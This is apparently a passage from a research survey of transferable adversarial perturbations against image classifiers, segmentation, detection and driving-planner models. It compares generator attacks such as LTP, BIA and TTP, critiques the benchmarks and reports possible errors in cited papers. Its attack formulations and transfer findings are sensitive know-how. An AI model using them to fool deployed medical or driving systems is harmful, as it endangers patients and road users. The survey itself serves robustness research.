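where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra guidance. GAMA and PDCL take this guidance from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They use its representation of text to push the altered picture away from its original meaning, in the hope that other models represent that meaning in a similar way. FACL works with spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine texture. It varies the frequency content of the training pictures and treats the bands differently in the loss, so that the attack depends less on the style of one image collection.

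A newer option is to use a different kind of surrogate. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a generator against two transformers that learned without labels, one sensitive mainly to structure and the other to texture. Its loss uses the queries, keys and values in the attention blocks, which determine how patches of the image influence one another.

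### Matching a target class

For targeted attacks, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, proposed TTP. Its generator learns to make the surrogate respond to altered pictures as it responds to real photographs of the target class. Let $p(x)$ be the surrogate's output for a picture after conversion to probabilities, and let $x_t$ be a photograph of the target class. The main loss is

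$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x_t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_t)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. A second term repeats this for randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of the training pictures. A third compares how similar the altered pictures are to one another's altered copies with how similar the target photographs are to one another.

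Naseer and colleagues say that this removes the dependence on class boundaries, which differ between models. That is only partly true when the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because the outputs being matched are its 1,000 class scores. A surrogate trained without labels has no class scores to depend on. If the classifier gave the target class a probability of 1 for the target photograph, the second divergence would reduce to $-\log p_t(x')$, the ordinary targeted cross-entropy. The advantage of TTP must therefore come from the classifier's less-than-certain predictions on real photographs, the first divergence, and the two additional terms.

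In tests with VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP made DenseNet-121 give the target label for 45.53% of images. GAP reached 16.19% and CDA 16.26%. Such similar results are expected, given the constant term in CDA's targeted loss.

### Keeping the generator's early layers consistent

All these losses measure what happens in another network, not in the generator's own layers. Jeong and colleagues studied those layers. The generator has six residual blocks between the layers that shrink the picture and those that enlarge it again. The researchers grouped these blocks in pairs as early, middle and late. They divided each block's activations into two clusters, foreground and background, and measured how well the foreground overlapped with the true outline of the object.

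The overlap usually fell between the early and late blocks, from 37.72% to 32.14% for CDA and from 35.31% to 31.00% for PDCL. Jeong and colleagues report that attacks with a steadier overlap transfer better, and suggest that generators that lose the object's outline scatter their perturbation over unimportant parts of the image.

Their remedy is a second copy of the generator, the teacher, which changes more slowly. After each training step, its weights $\theta'$ move slightly towards the weights $\theta$ of the generator being trained, the student:

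$$\theta' \leftarrow \eta\,\theta' + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

With their setting of $\eta = 0.999$, the teacher is roughly an average of the last thousand steps. A consistency loss then compares the activations $g_\ell$ of the student and $g'_\ell$ of the teacher in the two early blocks:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\max\big(0,\ \tau - \cos(g_\ell, g'_\ell)\big).$$

The weights $w_\ell$ are learned, and the loss is zero once the similarity exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Jeong and colleagues add this loss to that of an existing attack and use the teacher as the finished generator, so attacking a picture takes no more computation than with the existing attack.

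The results support the method better than the explanation that steadier overlap improves transfer. Adding the method to LTP improved transfer even though the overlap became less steady (its standard deviation rose from 2.59 to 2.98). BIA's overlap was also less steady than CDA's, but BIA was the stronger attack on new image domains.

They also tested the components separately, with BIA as the starting point. The figures are the victim models' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

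| Training set-up | New models | New image domains |
|---|---|---|
| BIA alone | 45.17% | 51.07% |
| With a teacher that copies the student, no consistency loss | 46.49% | 51.63% |
| With the averaged teacher, no consistency loss | 48.23% | 48.46% |
| With the averaged teacher and consistency loss | 44.13% | 47.10% |

A teacher that only copies the student, with no consistency loss, should not change training, so the 1.3-point difference between the first two rows is probably variation between training runs. That difference is larger than the full method's 1.0-point gain on new models. The 4.0-point gain on new image domains is more convincing. Much of that gain appears with averaging alone, which weakened the attack on new models.

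### When training pays for itself

Poursaeed and colleagues reported that GAP took 0.28 milliseconds per image against Inception v3, and contrasted this with a per-image attack that takes several minutes. The comparison leaves out the time needed to train the generator. The 0.28 milliseconds may also be too low. On the same type of graphics card, a generator of the same family took 335.73 milliseconds for street scenes of about half a million pixels, which is 1,200 times as long for roughly ten times as many pixels as a standard 224-by-224 picture.

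Counting gradient computations gives a comparison that doesn't depend on hardware. Nakka and Salzmann trained LTP on ImageNet for 80,000 steps with 16 pictures each, or 1.28 million pictures in all. Suppose that training on one picture costs two units, one for the surrogate's gradient and one for the generator's, and that using the finished generator costs one unit per picture. If a per-image attack computes $S$ gradients per picture, the generator becomes cheaper after

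$$N = \frac{2 \times 1{,}280{,}000}{S - 1}$$

pictures.

| Per-image attack | Gradients per picture | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step attack | 10 | about 284,000 pictures |
| Plain attack in the benchmark by Li and colleagues | 100 | about 26,000 pictures |
| VT in the same benchmark | 2,000 | about 1,300 pictures |

Running a ten-step attack on 5,000 test pictures takes far less computation than training a generator, while running VT on them takes more. An attacker who must alter pictures as they arrive may still prefer the generator for its speed.

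Targeted generators can take longer to make up for the compute used to train them. A TTP generator serves only one target class. Naseer and colleagues trained each one on 50,000 pictures for 20 passes, with an altered copy of each picture, so training produced 2 million generator outputs. On the same assumptions, this takes 4 million units of compute per target. The generator saves compute over a 300-step attack only after about 13,000 pictures for that target.

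These counts assume that both attacks work equally well. Nakka and Salzmann used LTP's loss in a ten-step per-image attack, which had similar success on the surrogate but fooled new models at an average rate of 41.8%, against 86.8% for the generator. A generator has to work on more than a million pictures with one set of weights, so it is less able to exploit quirks in how the surrogate responds near a single picture. However, the ten-step attack was a weak baseline, since it used none of the techniques that make per-image attacks transfer.

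### What a generator can overfit to

A generator can still overfit to its surrogate. Nakka and Alahi found that LTP and BIA mostly disrupt neurons that respond to a single concept, such as a circular pattern of text, even though their losses cover a whole layer. Such an attack could fail on a model that relies less on that concept. Keeping the test pictures the same and changing only the model would show whether it does.

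The choice of models matters in this test. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* tracked a generator during training and found that its success kept rising against an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 but fell against an adversarially trained version of it. The paper therefore stopped training early for attacks on adversarially trained models. For a fair test, researchers should choose the stopping point using models other than the ones they attack in the evaluation.

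*AIM* (2025), which feeds the generator an additional image as guidance, warns that a generator may also overfit to its training pictures. One way to test for this is to attack the surrogate itself on three sets of pictures: the training pictures, new pictures of the same kind, and pictures of a different kind. A drop in attack success from the first set to the second means the generator has overfit to particular pictures, and a drop from the second to the third means it depends on their style or subject.

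Nakka and Salzmann trained generators against VGG-16 on either ImageNet photographs or chest X-rays, then attacked VGG-16 on new ImageNet photographs. Training on X-rays lowered the fooling rate from 99.9% to 78.7% for GAP, from 99.8% to 85.6% for CDA, and from 99.3% to 93.3% for LTP. This supports their view that losses based on class scores depend more on the training pictures. The X-ray collection was also much smaller, with about 10,000 pictures against ImageNet's 1.2 million, but size is probably not the main cause of the drop. In a separate test with ImageNet photographs, all three attacks improved little beyond about 5,000 training pictures.

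The last risk is that a loss works well for a few target classes and poorly for the rest, so a test should train generators for many targets and report the spread of success rates. The three universal perturbations that Poursaeed and colleagues chose to illustrate their targeted attack succeeded on 74.1%, 63.6% and 61.8% of images, all well above the 52.0% average for ten randomly chosen targets.

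Untargeted attacks can also depend on a few classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation made GoogLeNet assign most images to a few dominant categories. Counting how often each wrong label appears reveals this dependence, and testing the attack on a model that lacks those categories shows whether it can work without them.

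## Perturbation generators tested on new models, image domains and tasks

A perturbation generator is trained before it is used on the target model or images, so researchers can test it on a new classifier, a new kind of image, or a model that performs a task other than classification. The cleanest test changes only the classifier, and even then two large benchmarks give conflicting results on whether generators transfer better than per-image attacks.

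### New models

Li and colleagues took pretrained generators from the original code repositories, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and tested them on the same ten classifiers they had used for per-image attacks. For comparison, they ran their stronger optimiser, the combination of known per-image techniques described earlier, on the same surrogate. The perturbation budget was 8/255. The figures give the victims' accuracy under attack, so lower means a stronger attack.

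| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPF | 7.2% | 6.2% | 14.6% | 59.8% | 85.8% | 80.3% | 52.9% |
| BIA | 31.3% | 19.2% | 28.4% | 87.1% | 91.2% | 91.8% | 68.2% |
| CDA | 35.2% | 31.5% | 57.2% | 72.0% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| TTP | 44.0% | 32.1% | 59.1% | 91.9% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 77.9% |
| C-GSP | 52.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% | 91.8% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 80.2% |
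| Per-image, stronger optimiser | 3.1% | 7.1% | 10.2% | 29.2% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 31.1% |

GAPF is LTP under another name. Li and colleagues cite Nakka and Salzmann's *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, which introduced LTP, as the source of GAPF. TTP and C-GSP (the generator by Yang and colleagues) are targeted attacks, so their low rank in an untargeted test is expected.

On ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3, LTP is nearly as effective as the per-image attack. It reduces average accuracy to 9.3%, compared with 6.8% for the per-image attack, and is the more effective of the two on VGG-19. On the other seven victim models, average accuracy is 71.6% under LTP and 41.6% under the per-image attack. Tests on older convolutional networks alone would have shown the two attacks to be about equal.

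The comparison favours the per-image attack in two ways. Li and colleagues chose its combination of techniques by testing candidates on these same ten models. The generators may also have been trained with a larger perturbation budget than the test allowed, since Nakka and Salzmann used a limit of 10 out of 255. Neither advantage seems large enough to explain a gap of 22 points.

The choice of per-image baseline matters more. The plain iterated attack, built on ResNet-50, was far weaker than LTP, leaving its victims with 87.8% accuracy compared with LTP's 52.9%. With a weak baseline, a paper can therefore accurately report that generators transfer much better than per-image attacks. Yang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that per-image attacks easily overfit the image and the surrogate, and they proposed their generator as a new baseline for targeted attacks. In 2025, *AIM* still described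 per-image attacks as slower and possibly less transferable.

That view held up longer for targeted attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the generators TTP and M3D average 29.9% and 46.8% over all 13 models, against 14.8% for Logit, the 300-step per-image attack mentioned earlier. The only targeted attack with a higher average than M3D is L2T, a per-image attack, at 56.6%. M3D does better than L2T on VGG-16 (89.2% against 80.5%) but much worse on the transformer PiT (35.8% against 75.3%). *AIM* presents its attack as superior for targeted transfer, but in the benchmark that attack averages 23.2%, less than the older TTP.

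### One generator in three tests

For untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LTP averages 75.1% success, higher than 26 of the 27 gradient-based attacks they list and 17 of the 19 that transform the input. Nakka and Alahi also tested LTP, so there are three sets of results for it.

| | Li and colleagues | Nakka and Alahi | Wang and colleagues |
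|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | not named for generators |
| Budget | 8/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 |
| What counts as success | a correct label overturned | any change of label | any wrong label |
| ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 | 92.8% | 68.5% | 99.6% |
| Visformer | not tested | 44.6% | 98.4% |
| ViT | 14.2% | 11.7% | 53.5% |
| Swin | 19.7% | 17.9% | 94.1% |

The success rate on Swin, a transformer, ranges from 18% to 94%. Differences in how success is counted explain little of this range. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ViT and Swin had error rates of about 8% under weak attacks, so mistakes the models already made without an attack can hardly account for more than about 8 percentage points.

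The budget must explain some of the difference in results, but probably not all of it. With the stronger per-image optimiser, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the average success rate from 58% to 77%. LTP's success rate on Swin would have to rise far more than that to account for the whole difference. A larger budget may help generators more than it helps per-image optimisers, and running one LTP generator at both limits would test this. The attacked models may also differ, because ViT and Swin come in several sizes and Wang and colleagues name only the families.

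The surrogate is harder to identify. Wang and colleagues say they build attacks on ResNet-50 unless otherwise specified, but three of their generators, ADA, GE-AdvGAN and DSVA, fool ResNet-50 on only 68% to 72% of pictures and VGG-16 on about 90%. An attack rarely does so much worse on its own surrogate, so those three probably had a different one. LTP fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures and VGG-16 on 99.8%, so its surrogate can't be identified from these results. Without knowing the surrogate, nobody can tell which test is matched and which are shifted.

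The training data is also uncertain, because CDA has versions trained on different kinds of images and neither benchmark paper specifies which one it tested. For these reasons, LTP's 75.1% success rate can't safely be compared with the 52.9% accuracy in the other benchmark, even after converting accuracy to success rate. The 75.1% average also includes five defended models. On the eight undefended ones, LTP averages 89.0%.

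Rankings within a single benchmark are more reliable, but they depend on which models are attacked. Earlier papers on generators had attacked fewer than five models, and Nakka and Alahi extended the test to 41 ImageNet classifiers. The table lists the share of pictures whose label changed, with one attempt per picture. The last column is for the highest-ranked of the 40 single-neuron generators described earlier.

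| Victims | CDA | BIA | LTP | Single-neuron generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% |
| 7 transformers | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% |

Of the three older attacks, LTP works best on convolutional networks and worst on transformers. But Li and colleagues found that LTP outperformed BIA on every transformer when ResNet-152 was the surrogate, so the ranking seems to depend on the surrogate as well as the target model.

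Over all 41 victim models, the single-neuron generator averages 60.6% and LTP 46.1%. The improvement is broad, but BIA did slightly better on AlexNet and two sizes of ViT. Nakka and Alahi also used one of the 41, DenseNet-121, to rank the neurons, though this hardly affects the result. When they ranked the neurons on the surrogate instead, 40 attempts still fooled the convolutional networks on 95.6% of pictures, compared with 96.2% when they used DenseNet-121.

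### New image domains

Early tests trained the generator on different kinds of images from those it attacked, but the surrogate and victim classifiers shared the same categories. When the CDA generator trained on paintings attacked photographs, for example, both classifiers had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

Researchers now usually do the reverse. They train the generator on ImageNet photographs with an ImageNet surrogate, then attack classifiers that distinguish species of bird, models of car or types of aircraft. The attacker has no images from the bird, car or aircraft datasets. Jeong and colleagues report the following accuracies, averaged over the classifiers for each dataset.

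| Attack | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.6% | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| CDA | 67.7% | 77.7% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| BIA | 47.9% | 59.9% | 45.4% | 51.1% |
| LTP | 48.7% | 58.0% | 43.0% | 49.9% |
| GAMA | 48.7% | 54.6% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| FACL | 40.9% | 51.2% | 40.1% | 44.1% |
| PDCL | 42.4% | 50.4% | 39.0% | 43.9% |

The three attacks with the lowest averages all add some form of guidance to BIA's comparison of internal features. CDA, whose loss uses class scores, is about 19 points behind BIA. The two were much closer on new ImageNet models in tests by Li and colleagues (70.0% and 68.2%), which suggests that feature losses help most when the victim's categories change.

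Nakka and Alahi ran almost the same test, with VGG-16 as surrogate and three classifiers for each collection. Their best-ranked generator reduced average accuracy to 40.9% with a single attempt, 18.0% with ten and 12.4% with 40. The single-attempt result is the fair one to compare with the table above, and it is about 3 points better than FACL's.

That lead depends on the architecture. Against ResNet-50, at least one of LTP and FACL was stronger than the single-neuron generator on each of the three collections. Against SENet-154, the single-neuron generator was the strongest on all three. LTP's results vary even more by architecture. It left the ResNet-50 classifiers with 20% to 29% accuracy, and those of the other two architectures with 53% to 76%. The change of domain can't explain these differences, because all three architectures were trained on the same birds, cars and aircraft.

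Nakka and Alahi point out that all three architectures derive from ResNet, which could bias the result. When they ranked neurons on ResNet-152 instead of DenseNet-121, the accuracy left after 40 attempts fell from 13.6% to 9.5%. (The 13.6% should match the 12.4% in their main results but is slightly higher.) A held-out model that resembles the victims seems to help the attacker here, whereas the choice of held-out model made little difference across the 41 ImageNet victims.

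Nakka and Alahi observed that LTP and BIA produce nearly the same pattern for every picture, which may explain why generators trained on everyday photographs also work on close-ups of birds. If a generator's output depends little on its input, it behaves much like a universal perturbation, and unfamiliar pictures are less likely to make it fail. In their analysis of LTP, about 83% of the 512 neurons in the attacked layer hardly responded to the perturbation. The X-ray experiment by Nakka and Salzmann is consistent with this explanation. With the victim held fixed, LTP scored only 6 points lower when trained on X-rays instead of photographs.

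### New tasks

Segmentation models label every pixel and detection models draw labelled boxes around objects, so their outputs can be partly right. Jeong and colleagues therefore use the standard score for each task. For segmentation, this is mIoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. For detection, it is mAP50, the average precision when a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. They tested two models for each task.

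| Attack | DeepLabV3+ (segmentation) | SegFormer (segmentation) | Faster R-CNN (detection) | DETR (detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 71.9 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| CDA | 25.6 | 20.2 | 32.8 | 26.3 |
| BIA | 23.9 | 25.6 | 28.4 | 21.0 |
| LTP | 23.7 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 22.4 |
| PDCL | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.5 | 21.4 |

All four attacks cut the scores by nearly half or more. SegFormer and DETR, which both contain transformers, lose about as much as the other models, whereas the transformer classifiers resisted LTP in two of the three tests above. CDA, the weakest attack on new image domains, is the strongest on SegFormer but the weakest on both detectors.

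A perturbation that spoils the output in one corner of a street scene lowers mIoU, while a classifier may still label the picture correctly. A fall of 50 points in mIoU therefore doesn't mean that the attack succeeded on half the pictures, and dense tasks could look more vulnerable simply because more of the output has to be right. Jeong and colleagues do not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the fall comes from any disturbance to the picture. This control matters more because such different attacks have similar scores.

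In driving, a drop in a model's score can be far from the harm an attacker wants. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that turn camera images into a path for the car. Each planner converts the images into a map of features seen from above, scores candidate paths, and returns the highest-scoring one. The three planners in the GTRS family score a fixed list of between 4,096 and 16,384 paths. The fourth, DiffusionDrive, starts with a small fixed set of typical paths and refines them before scoring.

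The attacker in the main tests has full access to the planner and changes the front camera's image by up to 8/255 in 20 steps. The loss pushes the chosen path towards reckless forward motion, the edge of the road or abrupt braking. Bouzidi and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate on all four planners, but this is a very misleading guide to how often the attacks cause crashes, since the collision rate ranged from 25.8% to 50.7%. The overall planning score fell by 40% to 80%.

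They also tried pushing the camera encoder's features as far as possible from those of the clean picture, which is the idea behind LTP and BIA. Even with full access to the model, this was consistently less effective at making the planner choose unsafe paths than a loss aimed directly at them. A generator built to disrupt an ImageNet classifier's features would have the same disadvantage and would also have to transfer to a new model.

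These are matched tests, so they give no transfer gap. Bouzidi and colleagues report transfer between planners separately, in an appendix. Any average over those results would depend on their selection of planners, because six of the twelve possible ordered pairs stay within the GTRS family and only the six that include DiffusionDrive test a change of family. The researchers also optimise a single adversarial patch over all scenes and paste it onto a nearby vehicle. Its success on new scenes would not by itself show that it works on a new planner.

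### A critique of earlier tests, applied to its own results

Jeong and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations of generators for relying on single measures, using arbitrary samples and testing mostly convolutional networks, with few transformers or state-space models. All three objections are fair, and their own ImageNet tests largely address them by using four measures, the full validation set and 21 victim models from four architecture families.

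Jeong and colleagues' method keeps the generator's early layers consistent during training. Adding it to CDA lowered accuracy by a further 6.9 points on average across the 21 victims. The reduction averaged 13.4 points on eleven of them, but accuracy on the other ten rose by 0.2 points, so the method did not help there. Tests on convolutional networks alone would have missed this, because Jeong and colleagues report that the method helps CDA most on those victims. But when they added the method to LTP, it strengthened the attack on all 21.

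The table gives the extra reduction in each score, in points, when they added the method to six existing generators.

| Starting point | New models | New image domains | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 6.9 | 15.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| LTP | 6.3 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| BIA | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| GAMA | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| FACL | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| PDCL | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

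The improvement becomes more pronounced on new domains, as Jeong and colleagues write. They say the same of new tasks, but no gain there exceeds 1.4 points, and two training runs that should have been equivalent differed by 1.3 points on new models. Training each generator several times, rather than testing on more pictures, would help with this kind of uncertainty.

The averages also include cases where the method did not help. On birds, adding it to BIA lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding it to FACL weakened the attack, raising accuracy by 3.1 points.

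The fooling rates and accidental correction rates appear to be swapped for all six existing generators on all three collections, including the case of LTP on birds noted earlier. The rows that give the improvements seem to have the two measures in the right order.

Swapping the columns back makes the accuracies for LTP, BIA, GAMA and PDCL agree with their success rates to within about 0.3 points, but CDA's figures still disagree. The accuracy implied by CDA's success rate matches Nakka and Alahi's measurements almost exactly, while the printed accuracy differs from both.

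| Collection | CDA accuracy as printed | Accuracy implied by the success rate | Accuracy in Nakka and Alahi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.7% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Cars | 77.7% | 74.1% | 74.0% |
| Aircraft | 64.4% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

The printed figures probably come from a different set of measurements. This changes the new method's apparent benefit, which drops from 5.9 points to about 2.2 on cars and grows by 2 to 3 points on birds and aircraft.

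For FACL, the two papers give identical averages for each collection to two decimal places, except that the figures for cars and aircraft are swapped, so at least one paper has them the wrong way round. The success rates that Jeong and colleagues give for FACL fit their own order better, though they are still off by about 2 points. Because the two papers' averages agree so closely, they are unlikely to be independent measurements and shouldn't count as a replication.

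Tuning is a more serious weakness than a misplaced column. Jeong and colleagues tried five weights for the consistency loss and six rates for averaging the generator, then chose the settings with the best overall balance across the same tests they report. On new image domains, the results ranged from 47.1% to 51.2%, where lower is better. BIA without the method scored 51.1%, so one setting gave no improvement, and the reported gain of 4.0 points is the largest that any setting gave. Choosing the settings on separate victim models, as Li and colleagues partly did by adding 15 held-out models, would give a fairer estimate.

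The range of victim models is also still narrow outside ImageNet. For birds, cars and aircraft, the victims are very probably the same three ResNet-derived classifiers that Nakka and Alahi used, because the clean accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points. The segmentation and detection results come from two models each.

### When pictures, labels and victim change together

When a perturbation generator trained on ImageNet is tested on bird images, the results are harder to interpret than the name "cross-domain" suggests, because several things change at once. The images are now close-ups of one kind of animal, and the labels are species, some of which look very alike. The victim model is also trained on different data and usually has a different architecture from the surrogate.

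In the tests by Jeong and colleagues, BIA overturned 42.6% of correct labels on new ImageNet classifiers and 45.0% on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers. The attack did slightly better in the second test even though that test changes more conditions. This does not show that a change of domain helps the attacker, because the ImageNet victims include transformers and other families that resist these attacks, while the domain test probably includes only relatives of ResNet.

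The results for LTP from Nakka and Alahi show the same pattern. Built on VGG-16, the attack changed ViT-B's label for 11.7% of ordinary photographs. It also lowered a ResNet-50 bird classifier's accuracy from 87.3% to 23.6%, overturning at least 73% of the correct labels. The attack was much less successful against a new architecture family with familiar pictures and categories than against a convolutional model with new pictures and categories. This compares only two cells from different tables, but the difference is large.

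Fine-grained labels could raise or lower an attack's success rate. If two species of seabird differ mainly in the texture of their feathers, a small perturbation may be enough to make a classifier confuse them, and the attack would look more transferable than it is. But a classifier trained to notice fine differences may ignore the broad patterns that fool an ImageNet model. None of these experiments measures how much either effect contributes.

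Three tests could separate the effects of these changes. Researchers could first attack an ImageNet classifier with photographs from the bird collection, so that only the pictures differ, and count how often the attack changes the label the classifier normally gives. They could then retrain the same architecture on bird species and attack it with the same photographs. Finally, they could change the architecture and keep the bird data. The second test would still change the training data and the labels together, and separating those effects would require a classifier trained on new pictures of the ImageNet categories.

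## Attacks without the victim's training data or labels

In most tests so far, the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same images and categories. Li and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Jalwana and colleagues criticise it.

Researchers often train the surrogate on the same data as the victim, probably because anyone can download dozens of classifiers trained on ImageNet. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, warn that this practice has likely made transfer look easier than it is. It also occurs outside image research. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker can't query the victim and doesn't know its architecture, but trains the surrogate on the same portion of the data.

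For a victim trained on public data, the assumption is reasonable. For one trained on a hospital's or a company's private records, it isn't.

### Surrogates trained on scraped pictures

Jalwana and colleagues tried to measure how much shared data and labels help an attacker. They searched services such as Flickr and Google for ImageNet's category names and collected about 2 million pictures with a crawler. They chose 25 classes, removed irrelevant pictures by hand, and trained surrogates to distinguish 2, 14 or 25 of the classes, with about 1,000 training pictures per class. They then trained a version of the generator GAP against one or more surrogates, using random noise as its input instead of the picture. The victims were standard ImageNet versions of ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2.

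For comparison, they repeated the attack with ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. The table gives the average drop in the victims' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Surrogates | Scraped data, 2 classes | Scraped data, 14 classes | Scraped data, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not tested | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
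| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

(The text calls the largest scraped set 25 classes, while the tables of results say 24.)

Jalwana and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge of the victim's data and labels helps the attacker significantly. The last two columns suggest that it adds 3.9, 10.4 and 13.8 points. Both columns use the same surrogate architectures, so architecture can't explain the difference. But the ImageNet surrogates were also trained on about 40 times as many classes and about 1.2 million images instead of roughly 25,000.

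Either of those could matter more than whose pictures they were. Going from 2 to 24 scraped classes added 20 points for the three-network ensemble, five times the 3.9-point gap between it and the ImageNet surrogates. That increase can't be attributed to the number of classes, because each added class also brought another 1,000 pictures. The results are also erratic. Including ResNet-34 in the ensemble added 21 points with 14 classes but only 4 with 24.

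The scraped pictures are not fully independent of ImageNet, because ImageNet's creators also gathered pictures by searching the web for category names. Jalwana and colleagues describe no check for pictures that appear in both collections. They trained and tested the attack on six ImageNet classes, including tanks, gorillas and koalas. The surrogates had therefore already been trained on the classes under attack, which an attacker who didn't know the victim's labels could not ensure.

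Ten of the 25 classes on their list are not among the victims' categories. The first 14 are all ImageNet categories, and the description implies that the 14-class surrogates used these. If so, moving from 14 to 25 classes reduced the share of surrogate labels that the victims also have from 100% to 60%. The attack still became stronger with two of the three ensembles, so extra labels that the victims lack don't seem to weaken it much.

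Jalwana and colleagues also reversed the roles, using ImageNet models as surrogates and models trained on scraped pictures as victims. They expected transfer to improve as the victim's number of classes approached the surrogate's. It did with both four-network ensembles, but with the three-network ensemble the drop grew from 33.8 points with 2 classes to 43.9 with 14, then shrank to 27.3 with 24. The 27.3 may be misplaced, because the paper's averages for 14-class and 25-class victims match the individual results only if it is swapped with a 32.1 from another ensemble. The three-network results still peak at 14 classes after the swap.

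From the same experiment, they conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust, since these lost 31 points of accuracy on average and 25-class models lost 50. But two-class models start closer to chance. Theirs started at about 92% accuracy, and chance is 50%, a gap of 42 points. The 25-class models started at about 82%, and chance is 4%, a gap of 78 points. The two-class models therefore lost a larger share of their gap, about 74% compared with 64%.

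The gap of 4 to 14 points is the joint effect of shared pictures, a shared label list, more classes and far more training pictures, and the design can't separate them. If each of these either helps the attacker or makes no difference, the gap is an upper limit on the effect of shared pictures alone. That condition is doubtful, because with the ResNet ensemble the attack was stronger with 14 classes than with 24.

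Adversarial examples made with surrogates trained on about 25,000 images scraped from the web lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by more than 50 percentage points. For a classifier of ordinary objects, keeping the training images private is therefore unlikely to give much protection.

### Different pictures, same labels

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, ran a much cleaner test of the effect of shared training data. They split the development images of three medical collections (photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue) into halves, with no patient in both halves of a collection. The victim trained on one half. The surrogate trained on the same half, the other half, or 50% of the other half, with the labels unchanged, and had either the victim's architecture or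 a different one.

They report AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower AUC means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | The victim's half | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
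| Same | The other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | 50% of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | The victim's half | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | The other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | 50% of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

With the same architecture, training the surrogate on separate images weakened the attack, raising the victim's AUC by 0.08 to 0.26. The separate images came from the same source, in the same quantity and with the same labels, so the change of images caused the difference. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar weakening with handwritten digits, and this result extends the finding to deep networks on realistic tasks.

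The effect of separate data depends heavily on architecture, however. When the surrogate's architecture differed from the victim's, separate images raised the AUC by 0.11 for the retina but by only 0.01 for X-rays and 0.03 for lymph nodes. Bortsova and colleagues write in their abstract that a difference in architecture amplifies the effect of separate data. The attack was indeed weakest when both the data and the architecture differed, but in none of the three collections did separate data weaken it more than when the architectures matched, and in two the effect nearly disappeared. Most transfer benchmarks already use different architectures, so shared data may inflate their results less than the critics fear.

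The number of images used to train the surrogate can matter as much as which images they are. With retinal images, halving the surrogate's training set weakened the attack more than switching to separate images did (0.19 against 0.12). This is another reason to distrust the comparison between 25,000 scraped pictures and all of ImageNet.

These figures are for a small perturbation budget, about 2.5/255, which Bortsova and colleagues chose because larger changes were visible in the X-rays. As a control, they also shuffled the pixels of each perturbation and added the result to the image. At this budget, the shuffled noise lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so nearly all of the attacks' effect came from the perturbation's pattern.

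The surrogate and victim can also share pretraining data, which neither developer thinks of as training data. Many medical classifiers start from weights trained on ImageNet. When both models started from ImageNet weights and had the same architecture, the attack reduced the victim's AUC on retina images from 0.94 to 0.00, so the victim ranked practically every healthy image above every diseased one. With different architectures, the AUC fell to 0.24. For models that started from random weights, the AUC after the attack was 0.44 with the same architecture and 0.55 with different ones.

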